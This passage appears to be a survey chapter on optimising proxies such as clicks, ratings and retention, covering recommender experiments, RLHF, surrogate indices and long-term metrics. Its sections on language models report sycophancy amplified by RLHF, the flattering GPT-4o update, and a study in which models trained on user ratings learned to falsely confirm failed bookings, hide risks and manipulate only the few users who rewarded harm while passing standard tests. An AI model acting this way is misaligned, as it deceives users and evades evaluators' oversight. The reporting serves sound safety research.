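| Setting | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Best by the proxy (ω = 0.19) | 61,099 | 986 |
| Best by the true goal (ω = 0.31) | not the highest | 56,539 |

In the model, when ω = 0.19, several early items fall well below 0.2 and pull the user's preference down. The user then asks for what they have grown used to, and the recommendations settle at about 0.16. When ω = 0.31, the early items overshoot about as much as they fall short, so the user's preference stays near 0.2. The proxy doesn't capture this effect because it is based on the assumption that a few early items hardly matter. Under that assumption, smaller steps look better because they cause less fluctuation.

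The difference between 0.16 and 0.2 produces a 57-fold gap in the score because the scoring formula, 1/(0.00001 + d²), is very steep. Here d is the distance between an item and the user's preference. An exact match scores 100,000, but a miss of 0.04 scores only about 620. A less steep formula would make the same error look minor. The printed formula adds up the scores over 100 items and measures d from the current preference, but the results instead fit an average measured from the original preference, which comes to about 1,000 for ω = 0.19.

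The correlation of 0.8 is also weaker evidence for the proxy than it seems. Half of the values of ω were above 1, and some were in the hundreds, which sends the recommendations far from anything the user wants. Those settings could easily score very badly on both the proxy and the goal, even if the two rank the few good settings differently, and only the ranking of the good settings matters for optimisation.

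A toy simulation like this can prove that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens or how much harm it does on a real platform. Here, a proxy correlates highly with the goal but has one wrong number, and using it to choose a setting gives a bad result as measured by the goal. As with the brake-light model, tests on past data could miss the problem. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call their example suggestive rather than compelling evidence. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) describes a general trade-off between simulations, which can explore hypothetical cases but depend on their assumptions, and studies of real users, which are more realistic but often short and limited by what platforms allow.

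### Evidence from real users

Experiments on search engines show how strongly a system's outputs can affect its data. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) gave more than 80 people a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results, and collected about 57,000 searches over five months. Moving Google's first result down one place cut its clicks by 42%, and moving it down two places cut them by more than half. Clicks therefore depend partly on position, so a search engine that treats them as a measure of quality is partly measuring its own ranking. The experiment covered immediate clicks, so it doesn't show whether anyone's preferences changed.

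*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which rankings and users influenced each other. Personalised rankings that rewarded engagement made the audience more polarised and its choices more ideologically extreme. The experiment measured the joint effect of personalisation and rewarding engagement.

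*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a larger field experiment that followed a real recommender for two months, on a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users. In spring 2022, the platform asked 28 celebrities to record short videos telling people to go to sleep. For one week, it ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users. The boost ended for each user once one of them had appeared in their feed.

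Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the group with the boost, and total use was 2.18% higher. The difference in late-night use shrank after the campaign but was still 3.6% in the eighth week. People who never opened the app at night showed no effect, as expected, since they never received the boost.

Luo and colleagues favour the explanation that the recommender had been showing some people less celebrity content than they would have liked. Because it rarely showed them such videos, it had little data that could correct the mistake. The reminders produced that data, and the recommender used it to choose more engaging videos after the campaign. This improved usage, the platform's main business measure, but meant that the campaign failed in its own aim.

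Random assignment makes it very likely that the campaign caused the extra use, but the explanation is less certain. In its favour, the mix of recommended videos changed in many categories and stayed different after the boost ended, which a passing interest in the reminders wouldn't explain. However, the share of celebrity videos rose by only 0.6% over the next eight weeks, compared with 3.9% for videos about games. Luo and colleagues reply that the categories that gained most tended to be popular with fans of celebrity content. But people who had got used to staying up later might also have watched different things at night, and the recommender would have adapted to that. To separate the two explanations, the platform could have excluded the campaign week's responses from the recommender's training data for some users who saw a reminder.

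## Does training language models on immediate approval make them mislead users?

A chatbot can influence the person who rates it, much as a search engine influences the clicks it learns from. If someone asks a shop's chatbot which television has 8K resolution and rates the conversation before buying anything, their rating depends on how well they expect the purchase to turn out. Most of what they know about the television comes from the chatbot, so it can raise its rating as much by giving a false answer as by recommending a good television.

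These ratings matter because companies train language models on them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the kind of answer people picked. The language model then learns to produce answers that score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

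### How a slight preference for agreement grows

The best-known result is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how a small bias in ratings can become a large one in a model's behaviour. Reward models usually treat the gap between two answers' scores as the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one to the other. If people choose an answer that agrees with a mistake over one that corrects it 60% of the time, the gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. In the ideal case, RLHF then reweights the model's original answers:

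new probability ∝ original probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β is the strength of the optimisation. If only agreement affects the reward, each unit of β multiplies the odds of agreeing by 1.5. A model that originally agreed with 20% of mistakes would agree with 27% of them at β = 1, 65% at β = 5 and 94% at β = 10, although the raters preferred agreement only slightly.

The same process reduces sycophancy if raters prefer corrections. Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On average, the agreeing answers scored higher on about 30–40% of prompts, and the corrections scored higher on the rest. Selecting the highest-scoring of several generated answers increased sycophancy on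 the first group of prompts and reduced it on the second.

Raters may favour agreement because it seems kinder or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if shared mistakes are an important cause, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. The AI newsletter Interconnects also argues that this arrangement probably causes sycophancy. A chatbot's thumbs-up button is an example, since users rate replies to their own prompts.

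### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models used in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

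The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI didn't report testing each change separately, so how much the ratings contributed is uncertain. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

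Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the update. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. Its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. OpenAI went with the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

A somewhat longer test might not have helped. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports, citing four employees, that users who tried this version were also more likely to return to it daily. Some people stayed attached to GPT-4o for much longer. When OpenAI planned to retire the model in February 2026, users protested, partly because they found its successor cold. About 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people. They may have had good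 reasons to like it, but months of use clearly don't turn everyone against an agreeable model.

OpenAI promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block the release. For GPT-5, it also scored answers for sycophancy during training and used the score as a reward signal. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the average sycophancy score on a fixed set of conversations fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

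This is good evidence that a company can reduce a fault it knows how to measure. But the penalty applies only to what the scorer classifies as sycophancy, and it doesn't show whether advice turned out well. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, but doesn't describe them. It also says OpenAI tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. The April version apparently did well on daily returns, so that measure alone wouldn't have exposed the problem.

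In October 2025, OpenAI reported another update, made with more than 170 mental health experts, to help ChatGPT recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support. The update made responses that fell short of the company's standards 65–80% less common. OpenAI also added a test for emotional reliance, a harm that a user's own ratings could easily miss.

### Training on simulated users

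The year before the GPT-4o episode, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what happens when a model learns directly from users' approval (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). Other language models played the users and gave the ratings. The researchers mainly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. They repeatedly collected its conversations and trained it on the best-rated as good examples and the worst-rated as bad ones.

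| Situation | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-style chat wants to do something harmful | support for the wish | encourage the harmful behaviour |
| A user wants to book a trip, but the booking tool fails | not mentioning the failure | say the booking had worked, or discourage the trip |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | the user trying it and enjoying it at first | leave out the risks |
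| A user asks a political question | agreement with the user's views | agree with even extreme views |

In the therapy setting, the researchers then had only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from details in their descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. A company that looked only at averages would probably have missed the change.

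Two remedies worked only partly. Adding ordinary safety examples did little, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data helped more, but in the booking task this filtering led the model to replace false confirmations with talking users out of booking, which was harder to detect.

The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the study can't show how common such users are. It also used models that are now old and small, the largest with 27 billion parameters. But Williams and colleagues cite some similar evidence from real people. In a study from the same period by Wen and colleagues, RLHF led models to mislead human raters on factual and coding questions.

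The task about trying something harmful also shows that a later rating can still come too early. The simulated user acted on the advice, had a pleasant experience and then rated the rest of the conversation, all before any of the harm.

### Rating advice after its consequences

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes showing raters what happened, or probably would have happened, before asking for their judgement. Its method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, uses a language model to simulate the user's decision and its result, and the rater sees both before giving feedback. The rest of training is the same as in ordinary RLHF.

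The main experiment is a shopping task. A customer can buy one of three versions of a product, such as a television, or buy nothing. The chatbot can see each version's price and eight features, though some features are left unspecified. The customer can't see the features and has one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution. In some cases, the customer also can't see the prices, or wants the cheapest version that meets the requirement.

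The researchers can calculate the true utility of each decision:

- Buying nothing scores 0.
- Buying something that fails the requirement scores −1.
- Buying something suitable scores the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid.

In one example, television A cost $1,860 and television C cost $1,438, both with 8K resolution. Television B cost $1,010, and its resolution was unspecified. Buying C scores 1, and buying A scores 1,438/1,860, or 0.77. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings said that B had 8K resolution, and the customer bought it. The chatbot trained with simulated outcomes correctly recommended C.

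Liang and colleagues distinguish two estimates of how well a customer's decision will turn out. The foresight value is based on the customer's beliefs after the conversation, which the chatbot can influence, while the hindsight value is based on the beliefs of a simulator that hasn't seen the conversation. In both cases, the chatbot can affect what the customer decides, as it should, but under the hindsight value it can't change how good the result of that decision appears.

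An invented example shows why this helps. A shop has one television of unspecified resolution, and the true chance that it has 8K is 30%. Buying it scores 1 if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't.

| | Chatbot says it has 8K | Chatbot says the resolution is unspecified |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's estimate that it has 8K | 95% | 30% |
| Customer's decision | buys | leaves |
| Foresight value | 0.90 | 0 |
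| Hindsight value, accurate simulator (30%) | −0.40 | 0 |
| Hindsight value, inaccurate simulator (45%) | −0.10 | 0 |

Unlike training on foresight, which rewards the false answer, training on hindsight rewards the honest one, even though the second simulator is wrong by 15 percentage points. An imperfect simulator can therefore rank the two answers correctly. It would rank them incorrectly if it estimated the chance of 8K at more than 50%, because the false answer would then score more than 0. Even then, the chatbot couldn't increase the simulator's error by making bolder claims, as it could if the simulator read the conversation and treated those claims as true.

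### Results with simulated and real customers

The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small open models. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcomes and chose which of two shops' chatbots had given better service. For each task, the researchers collected 10,000 of these comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation, plus a separate test set of 1,200 examples. The shopping results below are for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1.

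| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After outcomes simulated by the 70B model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After outcomes simulated by the chatbot's own 7B model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

As training on immediate feedback went on, satisfaction rose while true utility fell. The smaller simulator was less accurate but still gave most of the benefit. These results used PPO, in which the chatbot keeps generating new answers and learning from their scores. With DPO, in which the chatbot learns directly from a fixed set of comparisons, immediate feedback led to a true utility of −0.51, which is bad but not as bad as with PPO. The researchers saw the same contrast between immediate and hindsight feedback in restaurant recommendations and course advice.

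The researchers then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B, both trained with DPO, on 200 people recruited online. Ten people used each version in each of ten shopping scenarios. Participants could ask about the feature they needed and the price, then had to decide whether to buy. They rated the chatbot immediately and again after buyers had learned whether the item met the requirement. Buyers could then keep the item or return it, and the researchers used this choice to measure regret.

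| | Immediate feedback (RLHF) | Simulated hindsight (RLHS) |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were nearly equal, so a company relying on them would have had no reason to prefer either chatbot. Yet people who used the RLHF version had an average true utility below 0, the score for buying nothing. Immediate ratings correlated significantly with true utility among people who used the RLHS version, but not among those who used the RLHF version.

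The study used real people but simulated purchases. The researchers assigned each person a requirement, and a typical session lasted about five minutes. The chatbots' replies were written in advance for only ten scenarios, so the study included many more people than different pieces of advice. The study gives strong evidence that immediate ratings can miss bad advice in this task, but much weaker evidence about how often that happens elsewhere.

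### Ratings in real conversations

A larger study of real use found a partly similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for signs that it might distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgements for them or take over personal decisions. Severe cases of distorted beliefs, the most common kind, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

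Ratings fell well below average when users showed signs of having acted on Claude's judgements or scripts against their own values. Some had sent messages that Claude drafted and regretted it at once. But ratings stayed above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, perhaps because most of them never noticed the beliefs were false. This fits the idea that hindsight changes a rating only if the person learns what went wrong. The comparison is partly circular, because the researchers often recognised the harmful actions by the regret users expressed.

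Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used 360 artificial prompts likely to produce disempowering answers, and picked the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers to each. The share of disempowering answers barely changed. So the reward model didn't favour such answers, as users seemed to, but selecting answers with it didn't make them much rarer either.

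### What simulated hindsight can miss

A simulated outcome shows the result of the customer's choice but may not show what would have happened with another choice. Liang and colleagues report a failure in which a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both had them, but A cost $950 and B cost $770. A chatbot trained with hindsight said that only A was suitable. The customer bought A and would have found that its racks were adjustable, with no sign that the chatbot had hidden a cheaper option. Showing raters the facts about every option would expose this, but those facts are often unavailable outside an artificial shop.

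Hindsight also has a horizon. Liang and colleagues prove that if raters see N steps of consequences, the comparison between two chatbots can be wrong by at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest possible rewards per step. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the total can't exceed 100. The possible error is about 36 after 100 steps but less than 1 after 500. This bound covers only consequences after the cut-off and says nothing about mistakes in the simulation. In the shopping task, the important consequence arrives immediately after the purchase, whereas advice about a career or a relationship may take years to prove good or bad.

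Some training methods can make a simulator's mistakes worse. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) tested a language model that initially gave nearly accurate probabilities for an action's results. Further training on a truthful judge's comparisons of which outcomes were more realistic moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that never happened in the situation. The model's forecasts then ruled out safe actions as too dangerous. Training on actual outcomes instead moved at most 1.4 points. In the television example, a 33-point error could raise the simulator's estimate from 30% to 63%, enough to reward the false answer.

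### Training on results instead of ratings

Developers may not need a rater when a computer can score the final result. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) describes a model that learns to advise another model partway through a task. The method generates several pieces of advice at the same point, lets the second model finish the task several times with each, and rewards each piece of advice with the average final score. Because everything before the advice is identical, any difference in the averages comes from the advice or from chance. Persuasive wording therefore raises the reward only if it leads to a better result. This comparison can't be made with human users, because a person can't return to the same moment to try different advice.

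Business tasks are harder because an agent's decisions can make their own consequences hard to see. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) uses simulated businesses to study what helps agents notice such effects. For example, if a shop runs out of stock, its sales records don't show the customers who left with nothing. A client that received too little may not cut its orders until weeks later.

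*AI Should Not Only Be Helpful. It Should Be Contingent* (2026) proposes that rewards in personal advice and education be based on how a user changes over a conversation instead of on ratings of single answers. Such a reward could favour an unwelcome correction that helps the user learn. But the system would have to infer those changes from what the user writes, and someone who has come to believe a comforting falsehood may write much like someone who has improved. Rewarding later outcomes also encourages a system to plan several steps ahead, which can make longer schemes for gaming the reward possible again.

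## How can a system be trained on effects that take months to appear?

A chatbot's developers can simulate the consequences of its advice. Companies with millions of users can often observe the real consequences if they wait, but they can't wait months for the results of every experiment. According to *Evaluating for the long term*, which collects the experience of 15 online platforms, large platforms each run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 experiments a year, and most experiments last two weeks or less.

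Short tests usually get the direction of a long-term effect right. Across 200 experiments at Netflix, two weeks of data would have led to the same launch decision as two months of data in 95% of cases. The exceptions tend to involve content quality, pricing, or games that charge players aggressively. When YouTube lowered the ranking of tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but higher than in the comparison group after three months. When Facebook tried sending people only the most relevant notifications, they spent less time on the site at first but more after a year.

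These figures may make reversals look rarer than they are. Companies usually stop a test early if the first results are very good or very bad, so few long tests cover those cases. Two months can also be too short. At the music service Pandora, some effects of changing the number of advertisements more than doubled between two months and one year.

### How Google measured what users learn

Showing more ads on a search page brings in more clicks at first, but people who see many poor ads may learn to ignore them. Google's researchers call this "ads blindness", and they call the opposite, a growing willingness to click on ads, "ads sightedness".

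An ordinary A/B test, which randomly shows some users version A of a page and others version B, doesn't isolate this learning even if it runs for months. The groups differ both in the page they see today and in what they have learned from earlier pages. Today's page usually has a much larger effect, and that effect varies with the seasons and other updates, which can hide the learning. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, found it almost impossible to correct for this variation with a statistical model, so they changed the experiment.

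The first design ends with a period in which both groups see the same page. Any remaining difference in behaviour must come from what the groups saw before. But this design gives no result until the treatment ends, which can take several months. A second design therefore adds a group whose members see version B for only one day, with new members drawn every day from users who normally see version A.

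Suppose version B shows twice as many advertisements. If the one-day group clicks on 3.0% of them and people who have seen version B for three months click on 2.7%, long exposure has cut their willingness to click by a tenth. Both groups see the same page on the same day, so seasonal changes can't explain the difference.

Google tracked ten changes to the number and ranking of advertisements this way. Each time, users' willingness to click changed quickly at first and then levelled off. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that whether it rose or fell depended on the quality of the advertisements people had seen or clicked, including the pages they led to. The researchers then built a model that predicts the long-run effect of a change from quality measurements available immediately. They had very few examples to train it on, because each example required a study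 of about three months. The model didn't cover changes to the page's design, which were much harder to predict.

Google used the results to change its advertising auction in 2011 and to cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues say this was good for both users and the business. They identified users by browser cookies, so the results might reflect something peculiar about people who keep their cookies for months. They consider this unlikely because such a peculiarity wouldn't explain why ad quality predicted the learning so well.

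### Predicting late outcomes from early ones

Google's model uses surrogates, early measurements that predict a long-run outcome. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) gives a general method that combines an experiment too recent to have long-run results with older records that contain the early measurements and the long-run outcome, but no information about the treatment.

The researcher first uses the older records to predict the outcome from the early measurements (s) and people's background characteristics (x). This prediction is the surrogate index:

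index(s, x) = E[outcome | s, x]

The researcher then calculates the index for everyone in the experiment and compares the groups:

estimated long-run effect = average index with treatment − average index without

Suppose a school district tries smaller classes and wants to know how they affect graduation. In its older records, each extra point in maths is associated with a 0.4 percentage point higher chance of graduating, and each extra point in reading with a 0.6 percentage point higher chance. If smaller classes raise maths scores by 5 points and reading scores by 2, the estimated effect on graduation is 5 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.6 = 3.2 percentage points.

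The method assumes that the experiment assigned the treatment fairly, ideally at random, and that early measurements predict the outcome equally well in both sets of data. Its key assumption, called surrogacy, is that the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogates:

treatment → surrogates → outcome

Surrogacy fails if the treatment also affects the outcome in ways that bypass the surrogates. For example, smaller classes might improve social skills that the tests don't measure. Surrogacy also generally fails if a hidden confounder influences both the surrogates and the outcome. Researchers can't detect either problem from the two datasets, because neither dataset contains both the treatment and the long-run outcome.

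Optimising a surrogate can break these assumptions, as in other cases of causal Goodhart. Athey and colleagues give the example of a company that uses clicks on an advertisement to predict purchases. If its past advertisements were informative, people who clicked were often interested in the product. A clickbait advertisement gets clicks from people who aren't interested, so the index predicts too many purchases. Adding the time people spend on the company's website as a second surrogate would probably reduce the error.

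A participant in *Evaluating for the long term* described a similar mistake. A company might find that people who are active on day 7 also tend to be active on day 60, and then send everyone a notification every seven days. The notifications raise activity on day 7 without forming a habit.

### A test with nine years of data

Athey and colleagues tested their method on a job training programme for welfare recipients in California, where researchers had followed people for 36 quarters. In Riverside County, the programme raised the average employment rate over those nine years by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues set the long-run Riverside results aside, built an index from three other counties and checked how many quarters of data they would have needed to estimate that effect. The table compares the index with a simpler estimate, which assumes that the average effect so far will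 last.

| Quarters of data | Average effect so far (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

The Riverside programme encouraged people to take any job they could find, and its large early effect faded. The simple estimate was therefore far too high for years. The index was close after six quarters because it used data from the other counties on how well early employment predicts later employment.

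The test was easy in some respects. The other counties ran the same programme, although with more emphasis on training, and the nine-year average includes the early quarters used to predict it. Athey and colleagues also knew that six quarters were enough only because they already had the long-run results. With one quarter, the index gave an estimate of about a sixth of the true effect. The researchers recommend building a library of surrogates that have matched long-run results in several past studies.

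A surrogate index can also guide decisions. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) describes a company that wanted to raise its revenue over 18 months by choosing which customers got special treatment. A policy trained on one to six months of revenue did not detectably beat the company's existing practice. A policy trained on a surrogate index performed similarly to one trained on actual 18-month revenue, though *Evaluating for the long term* notes that this comparison had little power to detect a difference.

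Building an index from older records is risky on online platforms because people with more free time are more active both now and later. In a 21-month experiment at Pandora, estimates from ordinary user records were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign. The workshop participants preferred to learn surrogates from past experiments, but few companies have run enough long ones.

### When improving the surrogate harms the patient

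A treatment can make an outcome worse even when it improves a surrogate that itself improves the outcome. Chen, Geng and Jia named this the surrogate paradox in *Criteria for surrogate end points* (2007).

Suppose a drug is meant to give patients a regular heartbeat and has no other effect. Out of 1,000 patients, 300 are fragile and die if their heartbeat is irregular. The other 700 are robust and survive either way. Doctors can't tell the two groups apart.

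| | Fragile (300) | Robust (700) | All (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular heartbeat without the drug | 270 | 350 | 620 |
| Regular heartbeat with the drug | 210 | 680 | 890 |
| Survivors without the drug | 270 | 700 | 970 |
| Survivors with the drug | 210 | 700 | 910 |

The drug improves the surrogate, a regular heartbeat, which 890 patients have with the drug and 620 have without it. A regular heartbeat also improves survival, since everyone would live if all heartbeats were regular and only 700 would live if none were. Yet the drug kills 60 people, because it makes heartbeats regular in patients who would have survived anyway and irregular in patients who need a regular heartbeat to survive.

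Someone using a surrogate index would recommend this drug. Without the drug, all 620 patients with a regular heartbeat survive, as do 350 of the 380 others (92%). Applying these rates to the treated patients, 890 with a regular heartbeat and 110 without, gives about 991 expected survivors (890 + 0.92 × 110), 21 more than without the drug. The prediction fails even though the drug acts only through the heartbeat, because fragility, a hidden confounder, affects both heartbeat and survival.

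*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) shows how strong the evidence must be to rule the paradox out. In the simple case where a treatment acts only through the surrogate, the surrogate must improve the outcome by more than a threshold calculated from the data. In this example, making everyone's heartbeat regular instead of irregular would raise survival by 30 percentage points, which is below the threshold of 73.

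Something similar happened with a real heart drug. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug approved because it reduced irregular heartbeats, which are associated with a higher risk of cardiac death. Later trials found that the drug significantly increased that risk. The cause may have differed from the one in the example, since a drug can also damage the heart directly.

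*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions, from the statistician Tyler VanderWeele, for judging the danger in advance:

- Might the treatment harm the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate?
- Might a confounder explain why the surrogate and the outcome go together?
- Might the treatment change the surrogate in different people from those whose outcome depends on it?

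The answers rely on judgement, and some people can be harmed even when the average result is good. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) cites work that calculates limits on how many individuals a treatment could harm while their surrogate marker looks favourable.

### Learning before the results are complete

Reinforcement learning handles late rewards with a learned value function, whose estimates let the system act before the rewards arrive. Spotify's engineers simplified this idea into a score for each podcast, which Zhang and colleagues describe in *Impatient Bandits*:

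score = chance that the user tries the show × expected days of listening over the next 60 days

A show that 10% of users try and then play on 3 days scores 0.3. A show that only 5% try but then play on 12 days scores 0.6, so it ranks higher, whereas a system that counted first plays would rank it lower. The number of days played took 60 days to measure, so every newly released show got the same default value for that part of the score.

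Zhang and colleagues removed the wait by using each day's listening data as it arrives. Their model learns from older shows how early listening relates to the 60-day total. For a new show, it updates its estimate of that total every day.

As a simplified example, suppose half of past shows were habit-forming and averaged 12 days of listening, while the other half averaged 3 days. The estimate for a new show then starts at 7.5 days. Suppose 40% of listeners returned to a habit-forming show within a week, but only 10% returned to the others. If 4 of a new show's first 10 listeners return within a week, the probability that it is habit-forming rises from 50% to about 96%, and the estimate rises to 11.6 days. This estimate is available more than seven weeks before the first 60-day result.

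Choosing which shows to try is a bandit problem, in which a system picks repeatedly from several options and gets results only for those it picks. The algorithm tracks how uncertain its estimate of each show's value is. Before each recommendation, it draws a plausible value for every show and recommends the show with the highest draw. A show with little data still gets recommended sometimes because its draws vary widely.

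Zhang and colleagues compared several algorithms in simulations based on real listening records for 200 shows. One used only whether people returned the day after trying a show, and it kept making poor choices however long it ran. Another waited for full results and did about as badly for the first 60 days. The algorithm with daily updates did only slightly worse than a hypothetical one that saw all 60 days of results immediately. When new shows kept replacing old ones, the algorithm with daily updates had less than half the total loss of either of the first two.

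Most of the benefit came from what the algorithm had learned from older shows. Without that, it did no better than an algorithm that waited for the 60-day results. The method therefore assumes that the relationship between early and later listening is similar for new and old shows. The surrogate index requires a similar assumption, but here the 60-day results eventually arrive and can correct a wrong estimate.

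After a two-month test with hundreds of millions of users, Spotify adopted daily updates for its podcast recommendations. The tested version updated its estimates but didn't deliberately recommend shows whose estimates were uncertain.

### Pinterest and Taobao

Two systems described in 2026 use early signals on a similarly large scale. Pinterest, where people browse and save images, wants users to keep returning. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) first looked for behaviour that comes before a lasting rise in activity. They studied people who had been active on at most one day in each of the past two weeks, and tried to predict who would be active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. About 4% of the people studied reached that level.

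Saving images and exploring related ones predicted this rise. Light browsing across many topics seemed to predict it too, but the relationship reversed once the researchers accounted for how many images people had seen. They then added three rewards to the ranking system:

- a reward for later actions in the same session, such as saves and downloads, with less weight on those further away;
- a penalty for images that people open and leave almost at once;
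- a reward for images that interest people in something new to them.

In tests lasting three to four weeks, the first reward raised the number of successful sessions (those with at least one action such as a save or a search) by 0.36% and weekly active users by about 0.1%.

The effects of the penalty show why the length of a test matters. Its first version counted any image visit shorter than one second as a bad sign. Overall results on the home page improved, but longer measurement showed that less active users were becoming less engaged and returning less often. The home page was also taking activity from other parts of the site. Wang and colleagues then lowered the limit to half a second for less active users, and in a month-long test the number of active users rose among both less active and more active users.

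The first reward covers only the rest of a session. Wang and colleagues connect it to whether people return through a chain of correlations, in which deeper actions go with longer sessions and longer sessions go with a quicker return. They acknowledge that this evidence isn't causal. For example, someone planning a wedding might save many images and return often whatever the system recommends. The randomised tests are better evidence, but they support only a small effect over a few weeks.

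*DCEO* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese shopping sites Taobao and Tmall tried to deal with causality directly in their search engine. It defines long-term value as the amount a user spends over four days. The search engine ranks individual products, so it needs a score for each one that serves this goal. One model, the actor, creates the score by combining 17 existing predictions, such as the chance of a click or of an expensive purchase, using weights that vary by user and search.

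A second model, the critic, predicts a user's four-day spending from the user's characteristics and the average score of the products they saw. During training, the critic makes one prediction with the actual average and another with the average raised by 5%. The actor learns to produce scores for which this increase adds the most predicted spending. A more conventional method would look for scores that correlate with high spending, but those might only identify people who would have spent a lot anyway.

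By the critic's estimate, a 5% higher score raised spending by 2.2% with the conventional method and 3.1% with the causal one. Adding a second training goal brought the figure to 5.3%, but that goal alone reached 4.8%. It only rewards scores that rank users in the same order as their spending, after adjusting for their characteristics, so most of the gain could come from a better-adjusted correlation. The critic was also trained on past records, so its estimates are causal only if the recorded characteristics include all the important confounders.

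In a 41-day online test, which doesn't depend on that assumption, the new system raised spending by 0.36%, clicks by 0.36% and purchases by 0.12% compared with a standard score based on expected sales. The test shows that the whole system worked slightly better, but not that the critic's estimates were right.

### Long-term value for whom?

Returning users and higher spending are still proxies for what is good for people. The participants in *Evaluating for the long term* all agreed that platforms prioritize long-term business outcomes. These outcomes overlap with users' interests when people can notice a harm and respond to it. Google, for example, had a reason to show fewer and better ads because people had learned to ignore bad ones.

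The overlap is weaker when people don't notice a harm, or when the harm brings them back. The Chinese video platform's sleep reminders and the flattering version of GPT-4o would both be successes by most measures of retention.

The 2026 tests can't show which kind of case they are. Pinterest users hid and reported fewer images after the revised penalty, which suggests that they were less annoyed, but Wang and colleagues don't report asking them whether their time was well spent. At Taobao and Tmall, spending rose more than the number of purchases, so the average amount spent per purchase rose by about 0.24%. People may have found better products, or the search engine may have steered them towards more expensive ones.

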